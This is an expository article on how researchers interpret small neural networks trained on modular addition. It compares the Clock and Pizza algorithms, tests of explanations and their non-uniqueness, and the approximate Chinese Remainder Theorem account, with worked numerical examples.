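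This analysis can mislead unless researchers first sort the neurons by frequency. Zhong and colleagues applied principal component analysis to whole embeddings and found some puzzling shapes that were not circles. McCracken and colleagues repeated the analysis with a Fourier transform of each component and found that these shapes came from plotting two components of different frequencies against each other, not from a new kind of embedding. Two components of the same frequency gave a circle. In a network trained on addition modulo 91, for instance, the first and second components both had frequency 35 and formed a circle, but the third had frequency 8, and plotting it against the first produced a looping, non-circular curve.

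With hundreds of networks, researchers need a way to recognize shapes without looking at each plot. *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses Betti numbers, which count the holes in a shape:

| Shape | Connected pieces | Loops | Enclosed hollows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A network gives only a finite set of points, so the researchers had to infer the holes. Persistent homology does this by joining points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increasing that distance. Small gaps between neighboring points close almost at once, while a real hole stays open over a wide range of distances. The researchers applied this method to the 3,481 points of each cluster to compare architectures and layers.

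The method can miss small holes. Some logits appeared to form a disc, but every one that the researchers checked by hand had a narrow hole. Betti numbers also don't show which input each point belongs to. A layer that arranged the pairs in a circle by a + b would have the same Betti numbers as one that arranged them by a − b, although only the first would have the information needed for the answer. The shapes are therefore most informative alongside plots that color each point by its correct answer.

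### Testing the whole network

The simplest test of a complete explanation compares the network's logits with a predicted formula, as Nanda and colleagues did with their sum of cosines. McCracken and colleagues added up what each cluster, meaning all the neurons of one frequency, contributes to the logit of each candidate answer. They then raised both inputs by 2. If a cluster tracks the sum of the inputs, its contributions should shift by 4 places, and they approximately did. The match was worse for a cluster of only four neurons.

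Agreement in the logits is weak evidence about the steps that produced them. A replacement test examines those steps more directly. The researcher swaps each neuron for its fitted formula, runs the network again and measures the accuracy. McCracken and colleagues applied this test to several architectures and depths. If accuracy stays at 100%, whatever the formulas leave out is unnecessary for getting the answers right. But accuracy can stay the same even when the logits change. In the example modulo 7 with three frequencies, the correct answer led by 3.5, so the replacement could shift every logit by up to 1.7 in either direction without changing any prediction. The loss is more sensitive because it also rises when the margin shrinks.

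Trained networks can also tolerate large disturbances. McCracken and colleagues multiplied the weights around a cluster by random factors e^s, with s drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. The loss remained stable up to a standard deviation of 0.225, which changes a typical weight by roughly a fifth. So a somewhat inaccurate formula may pass a replacement test because the network tolerates almost any error of that size.

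Researchers use ablation to test the opposite, whether the network fails without a part. The result can depend on what they put in the part's place. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that had to choose between two possible capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other questions, the lead hardly changed. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so the model needed a constant signal from them, and there was no sign that they stored facts about particular capitals. In a modular addition network, too, setting a neuron to zero could do damage even if its activity did not depend on a or b.

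An interchange intervention avoids this problem by copying a value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain group of neurons holds the angle of a. The researcher runs the network on 3 + 6 modulo 7, but gives those neurons the values they had in a run with a = 5. If the explanation is right, the answer should change from 2 to 4, the remainder of 5 + 6. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of such predictions that come true. This is a stronger test than ablation because the researcher has to predict the new answer, which a damaged network would be unlikely to produce by chance.

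Finally, a researcher can use an explanation to prove that a network is accurate. Running all 12,769 sums modulo 113 also proves this, but it requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make the proof shorter. For example, if the researcher can show that the logits always differ from the predicted sum of cosines by less than half the predicted margin, they can conclude that every answer is correct without running each sum. If the proof guarantees only a low accuracy, either the explanation is wrong or the error estimates were too cautious, and the result alone does not show which. Researchers have used both interventions and proofs on networks that compose permutations.

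### Why a good fit does not single out one explanation

All of these tests check whether an explanation is adequate. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether a given network has only one adequate explanation. They called this uniqueness identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely.

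They chose networks small enough to examine every possibility. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then followed the two usual routes to an explanation:

- **Circuit first:** find every part of the network that still computes XOR when the rest is removed, then find every way to read its neurons as logic gates.
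- **Algorithm first:** write down a candidate algorithm, then search for groups of neurons that pass every interchange test for its intermediate steps.

The first route produced 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. On the second route, the researchers tried only two algorithms. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

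One circuit from a similar network shows how this can happen. Méloux and colleagues read a neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff, with values above it counting as 1 and values below it as 0. For one neuron in the second hidden layer, two different cutoffs work:

| Inputs | Cutoff at 0.777 | Cutoff at 0.987 |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 0 | 0 |

With the higher cutoff, this neuron computes XOR, and in one valid interpretation the output copies its value. With the lower cutoff, it computes "not both", and in one valid interpretation the output doesn't depend on it and instead reverses the value of a different neuron. Both interpretations match the activity on every input, but they differ on where the network computes the answer.

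Here an intervention on that one neuron could help, because the readings differ on whether the output would change. Interventions narrowed down the candidates in this network but did not identify a single one, since four of the 56 logical formulas for XOR passed the interchange tests.

Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. Among networks where the search found any explanations, fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

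These counts don't apply directly to modular addition. An explanation of XOR has to account for only four possible inputs and two possible answers, while an explanation of addition modulo 113 has to account for 12,769 inputs and 113 answers. Méloux and colleagues also found that training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer explanations. In addition, a simple neuron has to follow one smooth formula over the whole table, whereas a logic-gate reading only has to put each value on the correct side of a cutoff.

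Even so, a cluster of simple neurons might be described as adding angles, or as detecting that a and b belong to certain sets of numbers and raising the scores of the answers that fit. Both descriptions predict the same waves, so the same R² supports both. This matters for universality because studies that report different algorithms may have found different valid descriptions of similar networks, and a study that finds one algorithm everywhere may have used a test so lenient that almost any accurate network would pass.

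There is some evidence that larger models have the same problem. Yavuz gave three small language models questions that need two steps, such as finding the country where the Eiffel Tower stands and then naming its capital. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, France, to Paris. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons on questions where the full group had this effect. For 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce the effect. The samples are small, and for the separate subsets Yavuz measured only the models' preferences, not the text they would write. But the results show that finding one sufficient group of neurons does not rule out another.

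Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a network's behavior has a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several explanations of it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will be enough for those who want a single one, and they suggest stricter causal tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out.

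*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers the case of a network with two parallel pathways that can each produce the answer. A circuit containing either one reproduces the network's behavior, so matching behavior alone leaves the explanation ambiguous. A stricter test, which requires the explanation to predict the effect of interventions on single components, removes the ambiguity. An explanation with only one pathway would wrongly predict that the network fails when that pathway is cut. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should at least state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, a study that copies activity between runs assumes that its chosen components include every relevant pathway and that the intervention does not activate a normally inactive parallel circuit.

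Sun and Toneva compare two networks without identifying the algorithm in either. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's internal activity should be about as similar to the other's as to that of its own variants, which gives a score close to 1. The score is 0 if each network is always more similar to its own variants than to the other network.

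To check that their method didn't give every pair of networks a high score, Sun and Toneva first tried it on transformers they had programmed by hand to solve the list-checking task from their sorting example. Pairs with the same algorithm scored high. Different versions of sorting averaged 0.43 with each other but 0.01 with methods that look for duplicates. They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, which earlier studies had found to use different circuits for working out who receives something in a sentence. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. To use the method, researchers must already know which parts of a network are irrelevant to the task. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took that information from the earlier circuit studies. If those studies found only one of several valid circuits, some of the parts treated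 as irrelevant may be relevant after all.

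## Can a change in architecture make a network learn a different algorithm?

The best-known evidence that a change in architecture can make a network learn a different algorithm comes from Zhong and colleagues, who trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary trainable attention, which can weight the two inputs differently depending on their values, and others had constant attention, which always weights them equally. Zhong and colleagues examined one accurate network of each type in detail and concluded that the one with trainable attention adds angles, as in the Clock, while the one with constant attention uses a different algorithm, the Pizza.

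*On the geometry and topology of representations*, a reply from December 2025, argues that both types of network use the same algorithm, so they are not a counterexample to universality. It shows that the networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought, but its appendix contains evidence of a remaining difference.

### Averaging two points

The Pizza starts like the Clock, by placing a and b on a circle at the angles α = 2πfa/n and β = 2πfb/n. It then takes three more steps:

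1. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).
2. Double the midpoint's angle but keep its distance from the center. The result is |cos((α − β)/2)| · (cos(α + β), sin(α + β)).
3. Compare this point with the position of each candidate answer c, at the angle γ = 2πfc/n. The logit is |cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ).

The last expression is the Clock's logit multiplied by |cos(πf(a − b)/n)|, which depends on the difference between the two inputs.

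The Pizza algorithm gets its name from the geometry of the midpoints. Modulo 7, four pairs add up to 2: 0 and 2, 1 and 1, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. At frequency 1, their midpoints all lie on one line through the center of the circle. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices, so finding the answer means finding the slices that contain the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the same answer at both ends of a line, because the ends are half a turn apart and twice half a turn is a full turn.

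For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the two inputs sit at 154.3 and 308.6 degrees at frequency 1. Their midpoint is at 231.4 degrees, and doubling that gives 462.9 degrees, or one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The direction is exactly right, but the midpoint is only 0.22 from the center, so every logit at this frequency shrinks to 22% of its Clock value. At frequency 2, the same inputs are only 51 degrees apart and the factor is 0.90. This frequency covers for the weakness of the first one:

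| Frequency | Extra factor for 3 + 6 | Margin in the Clock | Margin in the Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| All three | | 3.50 | 1.52 |

For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, the factor is 1 at every frequency, and the Pizza's margin with all three frequencies is 3.50. The Clock gives both sums the same margin.

If two inputs are exactly opposite each other, their midpoint is the center, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. An odd modulus has no exactly opposite pairs, but modulo 59 the factor can still fall to about 0.027. At any single frequency, some pairs of inputs are therefore almost impossible to tell from one another, so the Pizza needs several frequencies for a reason that does not apply to the Clock.

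### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues stressed that the Pizza never has to multiply one input by the other. It only needs absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They gave a small example based on the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, the doubled point is roughly

(|x| − |y|, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2).

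For 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, x is −0.139 and y is −0.174. The formula gives the point (−0.035, 0.196), whose angle is about 100 degrees, close to the correct 102.9. Eight ReLU neurons are enough to compute the formula.

Trained networks use more neurons and get a better approximation. In one perceptron that Zhong and colleagues took apart, 44 neurons worked on a single circle, and their weighted sum closely followed a cosine at the doubled angle. The sum works for the reason that Yip and colleagues gave: because the output shifts are double the input shifts, the neurons together approximate an integral. Its exact value is

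∫ ReLU(cos((α + β)/2 + φ)) · cos(γ + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(α + β − γ),

where φ runs from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle of the approximation. Its phase gives the position, its weights give the width, and its response to the input gives the height.

In their main network, Yip and colleagues measured the error of this approximation on all possible inputs and found it was 3% to 5%. They also proved a limit on the error without running the network on them. The part of the curve that produces the answer never has a slope greater than 2, so a rectangle's height can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding this up over the neurons, along with a term for shifts that aren't exactly doubled, limits the error for every input. The proven limits were loose, ranging from 48% to 70%, but a limit of 100% would have allowed the neurons to contribute nothing, so even these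 limits show that the integral describes something real about the weights.

The pattern was common in other networks but not universal. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and output. Of those 100, 78 had closely doubled shifts at every key frequency, and only 54 had shifts that met the researchers' criterion for roughly even spacing. The approximation's error was still below 10% for 295 of the 358 frequency clusters in these 100 networks.

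### The evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues' most direct evidence came from an intervention called circle isolation. They deleted everything from a network's embedding except two principal components, which left the numbers on a single circle, and tested the network on every sum. The network with constant attention got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as expected of the Pizza algorithm when the inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. The accuracy of the network with trainable attention did not depend on the difference. When the researchers kept the first six components, which form three circles, the two networks scored 91.4% and 100%, respectively.

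The logits were consistent with this interpretation. When each of the constant-attention network's three main circles was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

To sort networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures:

- **Distance irrelevance** uses only the logits of correct answers. It takes the pairs (a, b) with the same difference a − b, finds the standard deviation of their logits, averages this over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation across all pairs. It is close to 0 if the logits depend mainly on the difference, as in the Pizza.
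- **Gradient symmetricity** compares how a logit changes when the embedding of a moves slightly with how it changes when the embedding of b moves slightly. It is the average cosine similarity of these two gradients, and it equals 1 if they always point in the same direction. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so moving either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of moving one input depends on the position of the other.

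| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 99.37% |
| Trainable attention | 0.85 | 33.36% |

These measures are better at identifying a Pizza than at identifying a Clock. In a perfect Clock, every correct answer has the same logit, so distance irrelevance would be zero divided by zero. A high value means that any remaining variation in these logits depends little on distance, but it doesn't mean that the network adds angles. High gradient symmetricity is also nearly inevitable in a constant-attention network, because the network adds the two inputs with equal weight before its hidden layer. The only asymmetry comes from a skip connection that also carries the second input forward by itself.

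Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention by replacing each attention matrix M with rM + (1 − r)J, where J is a matrix of ones and the attention rate r lies between 0 and 1. Across many one-layer networks, low rates mostly produced the Pizza and high rates mostly produced the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary moved to higher rates. The researchers attribute this shift to extra width improving the linear layers more than it improves attention, which still supplies only one mixing proportion per head and position.

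This picture leaves out many networks, because Zhong and colleagues included only those whose first four embedding components were each almost a pure cosine wave. About 34% of one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on unseen sums met this condition, compared with only about 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The excluded networks included those with non-circular embeddings, which McCracken and colleagues later traced to pairs of components with different frequencies.

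The boundary between the two algorithms isn't strict either. Some networks had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggested that these networks might run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, but did not analyze one to check. They did show several Pizzas running in parallel at different frequencies. They also tried full trainable attention in much wider networks, with embeddings of 1,024 numbers instead of the usual 128. After several attempts, they found one with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In another network with full attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded. So networks with trainable attention can learn the Clock, but they don't always do so.

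### Pizza networks with Clock-like logits

A further complication is that a network can correct the Pizza's weakness without using attention. In their constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle, with frequency f, came with an accompanying circle at frequency 2f. Inputs that are half a turn apart on the main circle are a full turn apart on the accompanying one, so they sit right next to each other. The midpoint on the accompanying circle is

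cos(α − β) · (cos(α + β), sin(α + β)).

It already has the angle α + β, so the angle doesn't need to be doubled. The network subtracts the resulting wave, which adds a multiple of −cos(α − β) · cos(α + β − γ) to the logits. The main circle fails when the two inputs are opposite. In that case α − β is half a turn, so −cos(α − β) equals 1 and the correction is strongest.

For example, if the correction has 0.42 times the strength of the main wave, the factor in front of cos(α + β − γ) becomes |cos((α − β)/2)| − 0.42 cos(α − β). This factor stays between 0.42 and about 0.72, whereas it ranges from 0 to 1 without the correction. At frequency 1 modulo 7, it is 0.60 for 3 + 6 and 0.58 for 1 + 1, so these two sums now have almost the same logits, which were very different in the plain Pizza.

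These corrections had little effect in Zhong and colleagues' finished network, where removing the accompanying circles reduced accuracy only to 99.7%. They mattered more early in training. After 600 epochs, removing one accompanying circle from a similar network reduced its accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that the circles form to repair the Pizza algorithm's errors and that weight decay later prunes them.

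The corrections stayed strong in the networks Yip and colleagues studied. These networks also had constant attention, but the Clock formula fit the main network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86. To find out why, the researchers split each ReLU into two parts, x/2 and |x|/2. The logits from the absolute-value part alone fit the Pizza formula better, with an R² of 0.99 compared with 0.85 for the Clock. The difference came from a weaker second wave in most neurons, usually at twice the main frequency, which supplied the same correction as an accompanying circle. About 84% of neurons in the other trained networks had such a wave. Yip and colleagues set weight decay to 0.01, while Zhong and colleagues set it to 2 with the same type of optimizer, which may be why the corrections stayed strong in one study and faded in the other.

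A network that averages its inputs can produce nearly the same logits as one that adds their angles, so logits that fit the Clock formula are not enough to conclude that a network multiplies its inputs through attention.

### Discs and tori

*On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the networks earlier, at the preactivations of the first hidden layer. It starts from the simple-neuron model, in which each neuron has a shift φ for a and a shift ψ for b. A frequency cluster of such neurons forms a disc if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, and a torus if they are independent.

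When the shifts are equal, the cluster's table of preactivations has rank 2, because every neuron mixes the same two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. When the shifts are independent, the neurons mix four quantities, cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β, so the table has rank 4. Adding the two cosines together and the two sines together maps the torus to the disc.

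A constant difference between the two shifts would still produce a disc, because it only rotates one input's circle relative to the other. Zhong and colleagues had seen something like this when they gave the two inputs separate embeddings. One of the resulting Pizza networks had its largest logits when the inputs were a fixed distance apart, rather than when they were equal.

A network can also fall between the disc and the torus. If a neuron's shifts differ by D, a share cos²(D/2) of its variance lies in the disc's two directions. The rest lies in two directions that the disc lacks, cos α − cos β and sin α − sin β. When the shifts typically differ by about 11 degrees, or roughly two of the 59 steps around the circle, 99% of the variance is in the disc. If the shifts are independent, the disc's share is half on average, and each of the torus's four directions has a quarter of the variance.

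The researchers compared the two types of transformer and two perceptrons. The concatenating perceptron places the two embeddings side by side, so its hidden layer can weight them separately. The additive perceptron has to produce equal shifts, because it adds the embeddings first and its hidden layer receives only the sum. Constant attention has almost the same effect. Trainable attention is therefore the informative case, because the architecture doesn't force the shifts to match.

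The researchers downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had saved, one classified as a Pizza and the other as a Clock, and applied principal component analysis to one frequency cluster in each. In both, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc. The additive perceptron gave the same result. In the concatenating perceptron, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. The neurons in the Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were equal or close together, a pattern that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza. The results from the saved networks are the reply's best evidence because they come from the original study, but they cover only one cluster in one network of each type.

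To test more networks, the researchers estimated each neuron's phases both from its strongest activation and from its center of mass. They then compared architectures with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two collections of samples that is close to zero if both come from the same distribution:

| Architectures compared | Strongest activation | Center of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
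| Constant attention and additive perceptron | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Trainable attention and additive perceptron | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Constant attention and concatenating perceptron | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Trainable attention and concatenating perceptron | 0.172 | 0.195 |

In the main text, the two values for constant and trainable attention are slightly lower, 0.024 and 0.018. With either set of values, the two types of transformer are closer to each other than to either perceptron. All the differences are statistically significant, so the two types of transformer have similar but not identical phases.

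It is unclear how many networks the experiment included. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but the appendix states twice that the researchers trained 703 of each, which would make 2,812. The number affects the precision of the comparison, but probably wouldn't change the ranking, because the measured discrepancies are far enough apart.

For deeper networks, the researchers used Betti numbers, which count holes, to identify the shape of each cluster. They trained 100 networks of each architecture with one, two and three hidden layers. In the first layer, the clusters were mostly discs in both types of transformer and the additive perceptron, but they were tori in the concatenating perceptron. From the second layer on, the transformers and the additive perceptron had a mixture of discs and circles, with fewer discs under trainable attention than under constant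 attention. The concatenating perceptron went directly from a torus to a circle. In all four architectures, the logits formed a ring.

### What the first layer leaves open

*The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a short version of the work by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, argues that the Clock and Pizza circuits have equivalent geometry and topology and are "thus equivalent representations". Even if the first-layer representations match, the algorithms could still differ.

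If the disc were exact in a network with one hidden layer, every preactivation in the cluster would contain the factor cos((α − β)/2). A ReLU without a bias passes that factor on as an absolute value, so the cluster's logits would shrink to zero for opposite inputs, whatever its output weights were. Yet when Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in their Clock network, its accuracy did not depend on the distance between the inputs. Something outside the disc must have supplied the missing information. The reply does not report repeating this test.

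The missing part could be small. A component with 1% of the variance has about a tenth of the amplitude of the rest. For nearly opposite inputs modulo 59, the disc's signal falls to less than 3% of its maximum, so such a component could be larger than that signal. Even if a disc accounts for 99% of the variance, the remaining 1% may therefore contain what distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza.

Trainable attention is one candidate, according to the reply's appendix. In networks that have it, some neurons in the first hidden layer contain a wave in a + b as well as the usual sum of cosines. Attention therefore does some of the Clock's multiplication, although the researchers describe it as a weak nonlinearity that affects only some neurons. Their theorem rules out the Clock by assumption, because its conditions include simple neurons, which by definition have no products. The evidence against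 the Clock therefore has to come from how well simple neurons describe the trained networks. They describe most of the first layer well, but not all of it.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues describe the relationship differently in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*. They report that both types of transformer contain both motifs, with Pizza-like simple neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and in the logits. This is easier to reconcile with the earlier findings. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza are not disjoint circuits, but architectures may still differ in how much of the multiplication happens before the ReLU and how well they correct for distance.

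The concatenating perceptron is harder to include in a single algorithm. The reply argues that all four architectures compute the same map from a torus to a circle, and that the disc networks simply use a linear projection of the torus along the way. This map sends the cosines and sines of α and β to cos(α + β) and sin(α + β), using the same identities as the Clock. But any accurate network that starts with circular embeddings and ends with logits arranged around a circle by a + b fits this description, whatever it does in between. Using a linear projection of the torus is also a weak condition, because deleting both coordinates of b is such a projection, and a network that did this could not add a and b.

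The torus and the disc also lead to different behavior. If the simple neurons in a cluster have independent, evenly spread shifts φ and ψ, and each neuron's output wave is shifted by φ + ψ, then moving a or b around the circle has the same effect as relabeling the shifts. Because the shifts are evenly spread, relabeling leaves the collection unchanged, so the total depends only on α + β − γ, without the factor |cos((α − β)/2)|. A concatenating perceptron can therefore produce the Clock's logits from a single frequency, without attention or a correction for distance. An additive perceptron with a single pure frequency cannot do this, because its hidden layer does not distinguish between different pairs of opposite inputs.

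Zhong and colleagues had themselves found that concatenating the embeddings, instead of adding them, produced radically different results, with very high distance irrelevance and logits similar but not identical to the Clock's. They left these networks for later study. The reply explains them well, but it does so by showing that an architectural change gives the first layer a different geometry. The concatenating perceptron and the other networks may share an abstract algorithm, in which each neuron prefers one value of a and one value of b and raises the score of their sum, but they do not share a circuit.

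The original measures also still separate the two types of transformer, although imperfectly. The reply's researchers recalculated gradient symmetricity on every combination of a, b and c, where Zhong and colleagues had used a random sample of 100. The additive and concatenating perceptrons were at opposite extremes, and the transformers overlapped in between. The researchers concluded that neither measure always distinguishes constant from trainable attention, which is true of individual networks. Across whole collections of networks, though, the discrepancy between the two types was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they call a very strong difference in their appendix. For distance irrelevance it was 0.208, compared with at least 0.7 for every other pair of architectures. The two types are therefore similar in how their logits depend on distance but quite different in how symmetrically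 they respond to their inputs. Looking only at where each neuron activates most strongly would miss the second difference.

The appendix also raises doubts about how well the disc describes either transformer. It concludes from the original measures that both types are "far from vector addition", while the main text calls them nearly the same as the additive perceptron. On another measure, which counts the steps from each neuron's center of mass to the line a = b, both types are slightly closer to the concatenating perceptron (discrepancies of 0.70 and 0.64) than to the additive one (0.77 and 0.75).

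Finally, the two studies trained their networks differently:

| Setting | Zhong and colleagues | Reply, constant attention | Reply, trainable attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs used for training | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Examples per update | the whole training set | 59 | 59 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| Penalty on large weights | 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000025 |

The penalties in the two papers are not on the same scale, since Zhong and colleagues used an optimizer that shrinks the weights directly, while the reply's researchers added a penalty to the loss. Within the reply, though, the penalty is 25 times as large for trainable attention as for constant attention, and the learning rate is three times as large. Any remaining difference between the two types of network could come from these settings rather than attention. The reply also lists 1,024 hidden neurons per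 layer, although another passage in its appendix gives 512, the number in Zhong and colleagues' standard networks. If the larger number is right, the extra width might lead networks to learn the Pizza even with full attention, given how the boundary between the algorithms shifted with width in the original experiments. Many of the reply's networks with trainable attention might then not have counted as Clocks. The saved Clock network avoids this problem, but it is only one network.

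Later work has built on the reply's account without testing this point. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* examines small disturbances that make modular addition networks give wrong answers. It starts from the map from torus to circle and predicts that efficient attacks will target the frequencies the network uses, which its experiments confirm. The prediction depends on circular embeddings and sparse frequencies, which the Clock and the Pizza share. To separate the two, researchers would need to train both types of transformer with identical settings, select networks that the original measures classify as Clocks and Pizzas, and repeat circle isolation while removing the first-layer products and the doubled frequencies one at a time.

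## Is there one general algorithm behind all the modular-addition networks?

The Clock and the Pizza both describe what a network does at a single frequency. Nearly every accurate network also has to combine several frequencies into one answer, and McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks share an algorithm for doing this, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of similar numbers, and only one number belongs to all the sets. Two architectures can therefore compute a frequency's contribution in different ways and still follow the same algorithm.

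### The exact theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem recovers a number from its remainders. *The Chinese Remainder Theorem With Limits* (2009) traces it to third-century China and a puzzle about the size of an army. When the soldiers line up in rows of 3, two are left over. Rows of 5 leave three, and rows of 7 leave two. The smallest possible army has 23 soldiers, and the next has 128, because the pattern repeats every 3 × 5 × 7 = 105. The theorem guarantees exactly one solution per cycle as long as no two of the divisors share a factor.

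It also splits a modular addition into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, someone adding 45 and 56 modulo 91 can work with the remainders alone:

| | Remainder after division by 7 | Remainder after division by 13 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 45 | 3 | 6 |
| b = 56 | 0 | 4 |
| a + b | 3 | 10 |

The numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on. Those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88. Each list is a coset, and the answer is 10, the only number in both. (The main text of the preprint misprints 13 as 3 in this example, but its appendix has the correct version.)

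Waves can represent these cosets. Modulo 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 7, and a wave of frequency 7 depends only on the remainder after division by 13. McCracken and colleagues sketch a network with one neuron for each coset, 7 + 13 = 20 in all. Each neuron receives a wave that peaks on its own coset, and a negative bias keeps it inactive everywhere else. If every active neuron adds one point to the members of its coset, the correct answer gets two points and no other number gets more than one.

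These 20 neurons need waves in a + b as input, but a first hidden layer that only adds a wave in a to a wave in b cannot receive them. A network with such simple neurons would need one for every pair of cosets, or 7² + 13² = 218 in total. Most of the networks in these studies have 512 or more neurons, so they were large enough to learn the exact theorem.

### From cosets to approximate cosets

The exact method works only if the modulus has suitable factors. Prime moduli such as 59 and 113 have none, yet networks still learn to add with them. McCracken and colleagues had expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact method. Early results seemed to support this, because some frequencies shared a factor with the modulus, but a network often had only one such frequency alongside others that fitted no coset. The researchers also found no meaningful difference between neurons with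 the two kinds of frequency, so they looked for a definition that covers both.

The definition uses the step size d from remapping, the distance between numbers that are neighbors on the wave. An approximate coset is a run of numbers around some center c, taking k₁ steps in one direction and k₂ in the other:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

If the frequency shares a factor with the modulus, numbers in the same exact coset share a position, so the distance between them is zero. Otherwise, every number has its own position.

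Frequency 11 shows the contrast. Modulo 66, the wave has only six positions, one for each remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, the step size is 61, or −6, so numbers that differ by 6 have nearly equal values instead of identical ones:

| Number | Wave of frequency 11 modulo 66 | Wave of frequency 11 modulo 67 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.89 |
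| 60 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.999 |

Both waves are positive at 33 numbers. Modulo 66, these numbers form three cosets of 11, on which the wave equals 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Modulo 67, they form a single run, along which the wave falls gradually from 1 at the center to 0.07 at the ends.

Unlike exact cosets, approximate cosets do not fully determine where a sum lies, because the uncertainty grows with each addition. If a is within 16 steps of one center and b is within 16 steps of another, a + b can be up to 32 steps from the sum of the centers, and that range includes 65 of the 67 numbers. A single neuron that registered only whether a and b were both in its positive range would therefore provide almost no information about the answer. The useful information comes from how strongly the neurons respond and from combining neurons with different phases.

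### How several frequencies leave one answer

Suppose the correct answer modulo 67 is 30 and each frequency can place it to within five steps. Frequency 11 leaves the candidates 0, 6, 12, 18, 24, 30, 36, 42, 48, 54 and 60. Frequency 7, where the step size is 48, leaves 1, 2, 11, 20, 21, 30, 39, 40, 49, 58 and 59. Only 30 is in both sets.

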